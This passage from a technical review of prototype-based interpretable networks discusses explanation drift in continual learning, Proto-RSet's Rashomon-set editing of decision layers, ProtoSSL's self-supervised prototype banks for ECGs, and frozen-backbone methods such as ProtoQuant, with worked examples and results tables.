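An overlap of 0.73 is a large improvement. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 84% of their area, compared with 26% for the fine-tuning score. But 0.73 is an average, so some prototypes may have moved to a different part of the bird. Prototypes from the third task went through only one update and averaged 0.74, so a single update can cause noticeable drift.

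The measure also doesn't capture changes in how similar a prototype is to the region it highlights. A prototype can keep highlighting the crown while its similarity to the crown falls too low to identify the species. First-task prototypes had an average overlap of 0.71, yet in one run the accuracy on their species fell from 80.6% to 51.4% over the three later tasks, even when the model was told which task each image belonged to.

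### Old explanations or new species

The penalty has to be strong enough to protect old prototypes but weak enough to let the backbone learn new features. In Rymarczyk and colleagues' tests, a low weight led to more forgetting, and a high weight left the model unable to represent new species well. Of the mask settings they tried, the one that protected only the most similar position gave the best accuracy.

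Without any of ICICLE's components, accuracy was 21.6% when the task was known. The penalty raised it to 55.9%, and the new starting positions raised it to 65.4%. The experiments that vary settings and components measure accuracy but not overlap, so they don't show how much stability is lost with each gain in accuracy. The most accurate setting could be a poor choice for someone who mainly wants old explanations to remain valid.

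Freezing, the extreme case, keeps first-task accuracy at 80.6% and eliminates drift, but the model reaches only about 50% on later tasks. With four tasks, its average accuracy is 9 points below ICICLE's when the task is known and 4 points below when it isn't. With 20 tasks and the task known, the difference is 4.5 points, which is smaller than the reported uncertainty of either average. A hospital whose specialists have spent months checking prototypes might reasonably accept the lower accuracy to keep them from drifting.

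If a few old pictures can be stored, another option is to train a new model from scratch. GDumb, a simple method, does this using some stored pictures of each class. With ten pictures per species, and without being told which task a picture belonged to, it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with ICICLE's 35.0%. But the new model has new prototypes, so notes on the old prototypes would have to be matched to the new ones or discarded.

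Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, argue that a penalty that preserves old explanations also preserves their faults. They are criticizing methods that train a network to reproduce its own earlier heat maps. If the network has already begun to rely on the background, those maps reinforce the mistake in every later task. Their alternative, C³L, uses a language model to list visible features of each class, such as "curved beak", and a segmentation model to find them in stored pictures. Training then rewards the network for relying on those regions.

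On birds, C³L reached 79.7% accuracy, versus 73.3% for a method that copied earlier heat maps of the same type. C³L also receives outside information about where the important features are, so the comparison doesn't prove that self-copying caused the difference. Elisha and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, but the objection to self-copying should apply to ICICLE too, because its targets come from the previous version of the model.

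### Later models

Another weakness of ICICLE is that it adds a new set of prototypes with every task. *CIP-Net* (Di Valerio, Proietti and colleagues, 2025), which builds on PIP-Net, instead uses one fixed pool of prototypes for all tasks. A penalty limits changes in the activations of prototypes that earlier tasks used often, especially those with a large decision weight. Rarely used prototypes can change freely.

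On birds, CIP-Net scored 77.2%, 84.6% and 84.7% for 4, 10 and 20 tasks when the task was known, and 46.9%, 35.8% and 18.0% when it was unknown. These figures are well above ICICLE's, but CIP-Net used a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-tiny. With ICICLE's ResNet-34 and four tasks, it scored 67% with the task known and 37% with it unknown, only about two points more than ICICLE. Di Valerio and colleagues attribute their improvement mainly to reduced forgetting, but in this four-task comparison most of it disappears when both methods use ResNet-34. They didn't tune the ResNet version separately or report it for longer sequences, where CIP-Net's lead is largest.

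Without the penalty, CIP-Net's final accuracy on the first task's species, measured with the task known, was 14% instead of 83%. Plots of the average change in activation show that prototypes stayed mostly stable, though at least one protected prototype drifted. The paper gives no overlap score to compare with ICICLE's 0.73. It also warns that often-used prototypes may represent common backgrounds such as sky or sea, which the penalty would then protect.

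Sharing the pool creates extra work for the specialist. A prototype she inspected on the first 50 species may also support decisions about species from later tasks, so she also has to check what it matches in pictures of those species.

*CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) replaces prototypes with named concepts. It freezes the backbone and trains a layer in which each unit is meant to respond to one description. When new classes arrive, a penalty keeps the old units' responses to the new pictures close to what they were. The method creates substitute training data for old classes by shifting the features of similar new classes to the old classes' stored averages.

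Javadi and colleagues report 62.2% accuracy for CI-CBM with four tasks and 65.3% with ten, against ICICLE's 35.0% and 18.5%, all with the task unknown. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because they average CI-CBM's accuracy after every task, including the early ones with few species to distinguish, whereas ICICLE's figures are for the end of training. Averaging ICICLE's own results in the same way gives about 49% and 31%, from single runs without the recency correction. CI-CBM is still ahead by about 13 and 34 points.

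Another approach is to let the backbone change and move the old vectors with it. In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk (2026) do this for class averages, which they call prototypes. While training on a new task, they learn one map from the old feature space to the new one and another in the opposite direction. An additional loss penalizes the distance between a vector's starting point and where it ends up after passing through both maps. The first map then carries the stored averages into the new space.

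An engineer could try the same with part prototypes by fitting the maps to latent patches. In the toy example, a good map would move the red-crown prototype towards the crown's new position at (0.6, 0.5). But a map fitted only to new species may be inaccurate for features that occur only in old species. And if the updated backbone no longer distinguishes red crowns from orange breasts, no map can restore the difference.

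### Checking notes after an update

Fine-tuning can therefore invalidate a specialist's notes even when every prototype keeps its number, vector and picture. A note that was correct before an update needs rechecking unless someone has measured that prototype's drift.

The engineer can measure drift the way she compared a Proto2Proto student with its teacher. She runs the old and updated models on test pictures of the old species and compares the prototypes that have the same number in both. She should compare how strongly each prototype responds as well as where. For this she needs a copy of the old model and some pictures of the old species, even if she isn't allowed to train on them.

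The risk depends on which parts of the network the update changes. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) compares ways of adapting models for tissue images to new data. Explanations drifted most in the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3. Some methods changed only these networks' normalisation layers, which rescale features, but this affects features throughout the network. Explanations were much more stable in transformers with most of the backbone frozen.

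An engineer who wants to keep the old notes without rechecking them must therefore freeze the normalisation statistics along with the backbone's weights and the old prototypes. Each old prototype then gives exactly the same similarities for the same picture as before. The predicted species can still change, because the new classes compete with the old ones.

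## Many accurate models built on one set of prototypes: Proto-RSet

An engineer who freezes the backbone and the prototypes can still change the decision layer, which sets how many points each match is worth. Two models that differ only in this layer have perfectly matched prototypes, since each prototype has the same vector and heat map in both. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such models that fit the training data nearly equally well. The paper's system, Proto-RSet, lets a user remove a faulty prototype within seconds by switching to another member of the family. The family is also a good test of how much the reasons for two models' predictions can differ when the models share every prototype.

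### Many models that fit equally well

Different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose loss exceeds a reference model's by at most a small amount. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), this set tends to be especially large when the data are noisy.

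The models in the set can rely on different information. To measure how much a model relies on a variable, Fisher and colleagues swap the variable's values between examples and divide the resulting loss by the ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means the swap doubles its loss. They look for the lowest and highest ratios in the set. If the range is wide, one good model may rely heavily on a variable that another hardly uses.

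The full Rashomon set of ProtoPNets contains every combination of backbone, prototypes and decision weights whose training loss is at most some limit θ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing such a set exactly is generally intractable for neural networks. Donnelly and colleagues therefore train one ProtoPNet, keep its backbone and prototypes, and look for the decision layers that keep the loss within θ. Each training picture is then a fixed list of similarities to the prototypes, so the problem becomes logistic regression. Its loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. In most of their experiments, θ is 1.1 times the lowest loss that any decision layer can reach.

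### Cutting an ellipsoid with a plane

Let w be the list of decision weights and w* the list with the lowest loss. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss L near w*:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + gᵀ(w − w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*).

Here g is the gradient (the slope of the loss at w*), and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, so the middle term vanishes. The condition L(w) ≤ θ then becomes

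(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − L(w*)).

With two weights, this describes an ellipse centred on w* and everything inside it. With more weights, it describes an ellipsoid.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight in the decision layer. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, that layer has 400,000 weights, so the Hessian has 160 billion entries, which Donnelly and colleagues say take up 5.12 terabytes. They reduce this to 128 megabytes by letting each prototype add points only to its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and 4 million entries. Both sizes seem to be in bits mislabeled as bytes, since 32-bit entries would take up 640 gigabytes and 16 megabytes, but the reduction is 40,000-fold either way.

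For two prototypes of the same species, the Hessian entry is the average product of their similarities to each training picture, with more weight on pictures where the model's prediction for that species is uncertain. The entry is large if both prototypes have high similarity to the same pictures, even if one shows the crown and the other the wing.

Suppose a model has only these two weights and the lowest loss is 1, with both weights at 1. The limit θ is then 1.1. Let the Hessian be 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Setting the crown's weight to 0 and leaving the wing's at 1 raises the loss to 1.5, which is above the limit. But if the wing's weight also rises to 1.9, the loss is only 1.095, so there is a good model without the crown prototype. If the two prototypes responded to the same pictures less often and the off-diagonal entries were 0.5, the best model without the crown would have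 a loss of 1.375, and the user could not remove it.

Proto-RSet does the same in 2,000 dimensions. The models that don't use prototype j lie on the plane where its weight is 0. If this plane cuts the ellipsoid, their intersection is an ellipsoid with one dimension fewer, so the user can then remove another prototype in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the software reports that every good model uses that prototype.

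A user can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight. The part of the ellipsoid that remains is no longer an ellipsoid, so the software handles removals first and then searches for the best weights that meet the requirements. If no model meets all of the user's demands, the software can draw new prototypes at random from the latent patches of the training pictures and recompute the ellipsoid.

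Donnelly and colleagues describe the performance of these models as guaranteed with respect to the training set, but that guarantee doesn't cover new pictures or errors in the approximation. They took the ellipsoid method from Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), who applied it to simpler models for tabular data in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, an ellipsoid computed from the Hessian alone included more models above the loss limit than one of equal volume refined by further optimisation. An engineer can guard against this by calculating the actual loss of the model the user chooses.

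### Speed and accuracy

The main experiments used 18 ProtoPNets, one for each combination of three datasets (birds, cars and dogs) and six backbones (two each of the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet types). Each ProtoPNet was the best result of a 72-hour search over training settings. Computing the ellipsoid from the trained network took less than 20 minutes in every case.

Donnelly and colleagues then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each model, one after another. Test accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Setting a prototype's weight to zero is faster, but it lowered accuracy considerably.

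At least one way of retraining the decision layer also preserved accuracy, so accuracy alone does not set Proto-RSet apart. The article's text reports this for a version that deletes the prototypes and refits the remaining weights, while a figure caption reports it for a version that only penalises the unwanted weights. Both versions took much longer than Proto-RSet, and the penalty left some weight on prototypes the user had supposedly removed.

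### Coloured squares and skin lesions

To test the system with users, Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on biased bird pictures. They pasted a square at a random place in every training picture of the first 100 species, with a different colour for each species. They judged that 27 of the resulting model's 1,509 prototypes clearly showed a square, and asked people recruited online to find and remove such prototypes. Of the 51 people who finished, they excluded 20 who had found at most two of the 27 or had removed more than two prototypes that came from pictures without a square.

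The other 31 participants removed 81 prototypes on average, three times as many as the researchers had listed, and took about 34 minutes. Donnelly and colleagues then used each person's list with other methods, including ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*. ProtoPDebug fine-tunes the whole network with a penalty for responding to patches the user has forbidden and, optionally, a reward for responding to those the user wants to keep.

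| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 points |
| Weights set to zero | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 points |
| Weights penalised, decision layer retrained | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 points |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and far more predictable. It also followed instructions better. For one participant who had found all 27 prototypes, 6.3% of the prototypes in ProtoPDebug's model still showed mostly a square, compared with 0.5% in Proto-RSet's. The participant had overlooked all of those left in Proto-RSet's model.

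Accuracy was measured on pictures without squares, and on these the edited models were no more accurate than the biased one. The study therefore shows that people can remove the prototypes they object to, but it doesn't show that the model no longer depends on the squares. The edited models keep the backbone trained on the biased pictures, so a latent patch on the bird's wing may still be affected by a square elsewhere in the picture. Pasting squares of the wrong colour onto test pictures would show whether the squares still affect the edited models' predictions.

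The second case used a ProtoPNet that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Donnelly and colleagues found that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of these raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software reported that no model without the tenth would stay within the limit. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

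A prototype the model needs may still be a bad one. If the training photographs contain a shortcut, the loss will favour prototypes that exploit it. The warning that a prototype cannot be removed also applies only to the current set of prototypes. After Donnelly and colleagues added 25 new prototypes, they could remove all ten they had originally wanted to remove, along with nine of the new ones that showed mainly background. The final model had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original.

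For a specialist with notes on a model, the choice of editing method matters more than these differences in speed. ProtoPDebug can change the backbone and every prototype, so she would have to recheck her notes even on prototypes that nobody had complained about. Bontempelli and colleagues define a distance between the old and new prototypes, after reordering them for the best match, but leave it out of their final training loss. The splitting method in *Personalized Interpretability* freezes everything except the mixed prototype that it divides. Proto-RSet changes no prototypes, so her notes on what each remaining prototype responds to stay valid.

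### The same prototypes with different weights

Her notes on how much each prototype matters do not stay correct in the same way. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, removing prototype 414 roughly doubles the weight of prototype 415, although the two look quite different. In another, a model recognises a small seabird called the least auklet, and removing prototype 13 raises the weight of prototype 12 from 5.014 to 9.029. Removing a prototype reduces accuracy so little because, as in the two-weight example, prototypes of one species tend to respond to the same pictures, so one can replace another that shows a different part of the bird.

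The substitution fails when only one of the parts is visible. Suppose leaves hide the wing in one picture, so the crown prototype has a similarity of 4 and the wing prototype 0.5. In a second picture, leaves hide the crown and the two similarities are swapped. The original model, with both weights at 1, gives the species 4.5 points in both pictures. The edited model, with a weight of 0 for the crown and 1.9 for the wing, gives it 0.95 points in the first picture and 7.6 in the second. Such pictures must be rare in the training data, or the edited model's loss would have exceeded the limit.

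These two models would have a Prototype Matching Score of exactly 1 and no drift by ICICLE's measure. Models with matching prototypes can therefore still make predictions for different reasons. A distilled student that reuses its teacher's decision layer avoids this particular difference, but a student that trains its own may not.

An explanation that lists only the strongest matches can't show the difference either, because the similarities are the same in both models. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a picture's strongest match is a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8, but two emperor penguin prototypes also match, at 6 and 7. The emperor prototypes each have a weight of 10, and the emperor penguin wins by 137 points to 115. If both weights were 8, the royal penguin would win by 115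 to 111. The strongest match would still be the royal beak, so the explanation would look the same for both answers.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. With Proto-RSet, an engineer could describe the whole family instead by giving a range for each weight. The ellipsoid's formula provides it directly:

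w*ⱼ ± √(2(θ − L(w*)) · (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ).

In the two-weight example, the crown's weight can lie anywhere from −0.03 to 2.03. This range includes 0, so the user can remove the crown. If the off-diagonal entries were 0.5, the range would be 0.48 to 1.52, and every good model in the family would use the crown.

Zhong and colleagues calculated comparable ranges for their simpler models. Blood glucose was the most important variable in every good model for predicting diabetes. Other patterns varied between good models. In data from intensive care, one model's risk curve dropped suddenly at a certain value of a blood oxygen measure. Of 10,000 good models sampled, 7,012 had the same drop, but some of the others jumped upwards at that point. Donnelly and colleagues give examples of changed weights but no such ranges, so we can't tell from their results how many of a typical ProtoPNet's prototypes are essential.

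### A slice of the full set

Donnelly and colleagues state that Proto-RSet is not the entire Rashomon set of ProtoPNets, and that earlier findings about such sets may not apply to it. Proto-RSet covers only one backbone and one list of prototypes. A ProtoPNet trained from another random start could be just as accurate with different prototypes, and the ellipsoid contains no information about that model. The method also needs a decision layer that adds up weighted similarities, which rules out ProtoTree.

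Research on concept bottleneck models, which predict named features such as "stripes" and then use them to choose a class, suggests how much such a slice can miss. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten models with each of several methods and kept those that were accurate enough. They listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted how many different ones appeared across the lists.

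| How the models differ | Animal pictures | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concept predictor, separate decision layers | 33 | 19 |
| Separate training from random starts | 43 | 36 |
| Separate adapters, trained to predict different concepts | 59 | 61 |

The last row comes from a method that rewards differences, so it shows what is possible with the data. The second row is closer to what ordinary retraining produces. Even ordinary retraining led to a wider range of concepts than changing the decision layer did.

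Feng and colleagues also point out that models that share a concept predictor share its mistakes. The same applies to Proto-RSet. If a wing prototype responds to compression artifacts, it does so in every model in the family. The user can reduce the prototype's weight or remove it, but cannot make it respond to the wing.

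## Carrying a set of prototypes over to new tasks: ProtoSSL

The models in a Proto-RSet family share both their prototypes and their classes. Training ties each ProtoPNet prototype to a class, so an engineer who wants a model to tell young birds from adults cannot simply reuse prototypes that represent species. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by learning a bank of prototypes from unlabelled recordings and then linking the prototypes to labels. Its main data are electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin.

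### Learning the bank without labels

The bank comes from 8.1 million recordings of 1.6 million patients in the Harvard-Emory ECG Database (HEEDB). ProtoSSL cuts each ten-second recording into 19 overlapping windows of one second, and the backbone turns each window into a vector of 512 numbers. A prototype's activation is its highest cosine similarity to any window. Because the backbone processes each window separately, the score depends only on the second of signal that the explanation highlights, whereas ProtoPNet's score can depend on pixels far outside its box. But a prototype can't represent a rhythm that becomes visible only over several heartbeats.

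With 1,000 prototypes, each recording becomes a list of 1,000 activations. Training is contrastive, which means that it rewards the network for recognising which inputs belong together, in this case two recordings of the same patient. A small extra network compresses each list of activations into a vector z of 500 numbers. For recording i and its partner j, the loss is

ℓ = −log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / sum over n ≠ i of exp(sim(zᵢ, zₙ)/τ)],

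where sim is cosine similarity, n runs over the other recordings in the batch and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5 and recording i has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 to each of two other patients' recordings. The fraction is then 0.62 and the loss 0.47. Raising the partner's similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.40.

Song and colleagues apply this loss to the activations instead of the feature vectors used in ordinary contrastive methods, so the prototypes themselves have to capture what a patient's recordings have in common. This should favour lasting features of a heart over brief ones, although they don't test that.

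A second term keeps the prototypes apart:

L_spread = −average over k of log(distance from prototype k to its nearest neighbour),

with all prototypes scaled to length 1. Halving a distance adds the same amount to the loss whether the distance was 1 or 0.01, so the push between two prototypes gets stronger as they approach each other.

### Assigning prototypes to labels

Carrying the prototypes over to a new task requires some labelled recordings. For every prototype and label, ProtoSSL calculates a standardised difference between the prototype's activations on recordings with the label and on recordings without it. Each label then receives a fixed number of prototypes, 14 in the ECG experiments, and no prototype can be assigned to two labels.

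For example, a bank might have five prototypes, and two labels might need two prototypes each. The labels here are right and left bundle branch block, which are delays in the signal to one side of the heart.

| Prototype | Right block | Left block |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| P2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| P3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| P4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| P5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the right block is assigned its best prototypes first, it gets P1 and P2, which leaves P4 and P3 for the left block and gives a total of 4.7. Assigning P2 and P3 to the right block and P1 and P4 to the left raises the total to 5.8, the highest possible. To find this solution, the software gives each label one column per place, which turns the problem into a linear assignment problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves.

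P1 now belongs to the left block even though it is a better sign of the right one. The procedure also gives every label its full number of prototypes, even if none of them fit. Song and colleagues point out that most of the bank can usually stay unused, which makes poor assignments less likely. But one of their datasets, PTB-XL, has 71 labels and so uses 994 of the 1,000 prototypes.

After assignment, the engineer can fine-tune the backbone and prototypes on the labelled recordings or leave them frozen. Projection then replaces each prototype with the most similar window from a recording that has the prototype's label. Finally, logistic regression learns the decision weights, which let every prototype count for or against every label, since a patient can have several conditions at once.

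This makes the link between a prototype and its label fairly weak. On EchoNext, a dataset with 12 labels for structural heart disease, a label's own prototypes got larger weights than the others, but a standard increase in similarity raised the odds of the label by only about 3% more for its own prototypes than for the rest. Song and colleagues attribute the small difference to strong regularisation, which shrinks all weights, and to conditions that occur together. An explanation that lists only a label's own 14 prototypes omits 154 others that also affect the score.

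### Results on six ECG datasets

Song and colleagues compare ProtoSSL with two supervised baselines. One is a prototype network trained from scratch on each new task. The other learns 1,000 prototypes from 20 labelled diagnoses in HEEDB and transfers them with the same assignment procedure.

The table gives each model's AUROC, averaged over the labels. For a single label, this is the probability that the model scores a random recording with the label above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The first number in each cell is for the full training set, and the second is for 256 recordings (273 for PTB-XL).

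| Dataset | From scratch | Supervised bank, frozen | ProtoSSL, frozen | ProtoSSL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 0.805, 0.702 | 0.763, 0.667 | 0.810, 0.701 | 0.819, 0.739 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.805, 0.655 | 0.774, 0.648 | 0.806, 0.662 | 0.813, 0.728 |
| ZZU pECG (children) | 0.790, 0.658 | 0.696, 0.662 | 0.776, 0.734 | 0.815, 0.719 |
| PTB-XL | 0.900, 0.618 | 0.836, 0.739 | 0.881, 0.752 | 0.911, 0.768 |
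| CinC Georgia | 0.862, 0.643 | 0.831, 0.698 | 0.845, 0.709 | 0.883, 0.727 |
| CODE-15% | 0.962, 0.673 | 0.948, 0.897 | 0.949, 0.790 | 0.966, 0.815 |

With full training sets, fine-tuned ProtoSSL is the best prototype model on all six datasets. The frozen version narrowly beats training from scratch on the first two datasets but not on the others. With 256 training recordings, one of the two ProtoSSL versions leads on every dataset except CODE-15%, where the supervised bank is far ahead. The supervised bank had already learned 20 diagnoses, including six of that dataset's seven labels. Label-free prototypes therefore help most when the new labels differ from those available earlier.

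Explanations based on so few recordings should be treated with caution. In the smallest training sets, many labels have only one positive recording, so all 14 prototypes for such a label must come from that recording's 19 windows. These prototypes may reflect the individual patient more than the condition.

Using prototypes also reduces accuracy somewhat. A frozen backbone with the same design and contrastive training, but no prototypes, scored 0.824 on EchoNext, while ProtoSSL scored 0.810. Raising the number of prototypes per label from 14 to 83 closed the gap on larger training sets but made the explanation much longer. ECGFounder, a large network trained on labelled HEEDB recordings, reached 0.930 on PTB-XL and 0.915 on CinC Georgia without prototypes, well above both versions of ProtoSSL.

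The ablations mostly support the idea that ProtoSSL's advantage comes from training without labels. Training the supervised bank on 150 labels instead of 20 raised its frozen score on EchoNext from 0.763 to 0.784, still below ProtoSSL's. With a frozen bank, a learned assignment adapted from ProtoPool scored slightly higher than the fixed procedure (0.820 against 0.810), but it did no better after fine-tuning. It also took 10 minutes instead of 70 seconds. On the children's ECGs, increasing the bank from 1,000 to 7,500 prototypes raised the frozen score from 0.776 to 0.790, possibly because the larger bank contains more patterns that are rare in adults.

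Transfer was less even for sound. Song and colleagues learned 6,324 prototypes from AudioSet, a large collection of sound clips, and tested them on three tasks:

| Task | From scratch | Supervised bank, fine-tuned | ProtoSSL, frozen | ProtoSSL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sounds | 75.6% | 82.0% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| Emotions in speech | 60.6% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 60.2% |
| Identifying 1,251 speakers | 39.9% | 40.6% | 2.9% | 42.6% |

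On city sounds, where nine of the ten labels are also AudioSet labels, the supervised bank performs best. For speakers, the frozen prototypes are nearly useless, so the good result after fine-tuning depends on changing them.

### What medical students thought of the prototypes

Seven final-year medical students judged explanations from the frozen ProtoSSL and from the network trained from scratch on 20 PTB-XL recordings covering four diagnoses. They did not know which model had produced which explanation. Following Davoodi and colleagues, they judged the quality of a prototype separately from the quality of a match.

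The students accepted 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the other network. They found 82.9% of its matches convincing, compared with 67.9% for the other network. Both p-values were 0.0156, the lowest possible for this test with seven people, so every student rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. However, agreement on individual cases was modest (a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

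The network trained from scratch was the more accurate of the two on PTB-XL, but its examples were not better. Song and colleagues suggest that supervised training favors patterns that separate the labels, even if they are not typical of the condition. The study used only recordings that both models had classified correctly, so it can't show whether a convincing match would mislead a doctor when the model is wrong, as happened with ProtoPNet in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The students also did not see the fine-tuned version, which was the most accurate.

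### What two tasks really share

ProtoSSL transfers the backbone together with the prototypes, so the engineer doesn't need to match two unrelated feature spaces. But the finished models share less than the phrase "reusable prototypes" suggests:

| Component | Frozen version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | unchanged | retrained |
| Prototype vector | replaced by a window from the new data | retrained, then replaced by a window from the new data |
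| Example shown to the user | new | new |
| Label and decision weights | new | new |

Even in the frozen version, only the backbone stays exactly the same. The new model replaces each original prototype with the closest window from its own data. Suppose an original prototype is the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the closest windows at two hospitals have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, 0.96). Their cosine similarities to the original are 0.96 and 0.94, but their similarity to each other is only 0.80. A cardiologist's note on the first hospital's prototype may therefore not fit the second's, although both came from the same entry in the bank. With a frozen backbone, the engineer can at least measure this difference directly.

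There is good evidence that the original vectors have a stable meaning. Song and colleagues assigned prototypes separately for three datasets and compared the results for six diagnoses. Many prototypes were assigned to the same diagnosis in two datasets, and some in all three. By chance, two selections of 14 from 1,000 would share only 0.2 prototypes on average. Prototype 394 represented right bundle branch block in all three datasets. Its closest window in HEEDB, found without using labels, came from a recording with that diagnosis and its typical waveform. The evidence comes from a single run, and the researchers examined only one prototype in this detail.

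One ablation suggests a simpler way to preserve a cardiologist's notes. Song and colleagues projected all 1,000 prototypes onto HEEDB recordings once, ignoring labels, and trained only the decision weights for EchoNext. The AUROC was 0.827, compared with 0.824 for a similar number of assigned prototypes. With 256 recordings, the AUROCs were 0.741 and 0.720, respectively. In such a model, every task would use the same vectors and examples, so a note on what a prototype responds to would remain valid as long as the recordings were prepared the same way.

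The researchers reject this version as an explanation because the example may come from a patient without the predicted condition. That is a disadvantage for a doctor who expects a typical case. But someone who has already inspected the bank might prefer a fixed example with a reliable description to a new example with the right diagnosis.

Fine-tuning removes this option because it changes the backbone. A prototype's response can then drift, as it does in continual learning, and two fine-tuned models no longer have the same coordinates. Song and colleagues did not measure how far the prototypes drift.

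### Prototypes on frozen image networks

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) builds prototypes on a pretrained image classifier with a frozen backbone. The first training stage uses no labels. It assigns each latent patch to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity and moves each prototype towards the patches assigned to it. The second stage trains a decision layer with no negative weights.

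With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, ProtoQuant classified 87.6% of birds correctly, compared with 88.4% for the original classifier. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it scored 77.9% with a ResNet-50 backbone, three points below the original. In Sacha and colleagues' test, which alters pixels outside the highlighted box, its accuracy on birds fell by 1.7 points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. But its prototypes' purity was about the same as ProtoPNet's (0.47 and 0.46), so freezing the backbone isn't enough to keep each prototype on one body part.

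Explanations are hard to keep short when the prototypes are fixed. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most important prototypes per class, accuracy on birds fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further tuning after the pruning raised it to 86.1%, but tuned prototypes have to be inspected again.

A ProtoQuant prototype's score also depends on the other prototypes, because a softmax normalizes the scores for each patch across all prototypes. Suppose a patch has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to two prototypes. Dividing the similarities by 0.1 before the softmax gives the first prototype a score of 0.98. Adding a third prototype with a similarity of 0.88 lowers that score to 0.54, although neither the first prototype's vector nor the patch has changed. Janusz and colleagues write that deleting unused prototypes leaves predictions identical, but by their formula the remaining scores would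 rise.

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, use frozen vision transformers to analyse pictures of the digestive tract. They cluster the latent patches of each class into prototypes and describe a patch's similarity to each prototype as low, medium or high. Rules then combine these descriptions, for example "if similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is high and to normal prototype 1 is low, the patch is abnormal". For one dataset, the method needed 35 rules, none with more than six conditions.

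Keeping the backbone, prototypes and rules fixed also made it possible to compare real polyp pictures with pictures from StyleGAN, an image generator. Abnormal prototype 6 was the closest polyp prototype for 10% of the patches in the real pictures but for none in the StyleGAN pictures. The generator had evidently failed to reproduce one kind of polyp tissue.

### Sharing a backbone and replacing it

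Two teams that use the same frozen backbone can compare their prototypes directly, without fitting a rotation or using relative representations, as long as they take features from the same layer and prepare their inputs in the same way. Song and colleagues, for instance, rescale ECGs with statistics from each dataset, so the same recording can produce different vectors in two tasks even with a frozen backbone.

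Any trained layer between the backbone and the prototypes also changes the coordinates. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns 1,024 prototypes without labels on a frozen DINOv2, but first combines features from several DINOv2 layers with a small trained module. Two teams that trained this module separately could not assume that their prototypes were comparable. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) describes a design without such a module, so its vectors stay in the original DINOv3 space. Each prototype is a set of vectors, so comparing two prototypes would require matching the members of their sets.

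Prototypes that share coordinates can be compared, but they can still differ. Song and colleagues tried several ways of choosing prototypes in ECGFounder's frozen feature space. On EchoNext, prototypes from clustering reached an AUROC of 0.785, and randomly chosen vectors, projected onto real windows, reached 0.788. Two teams could therefore get almost equally accurate models from very different sets of prototypes. Tredowicz and colleagues' three runs on one frozen transformer also divided beagles into parts differently.

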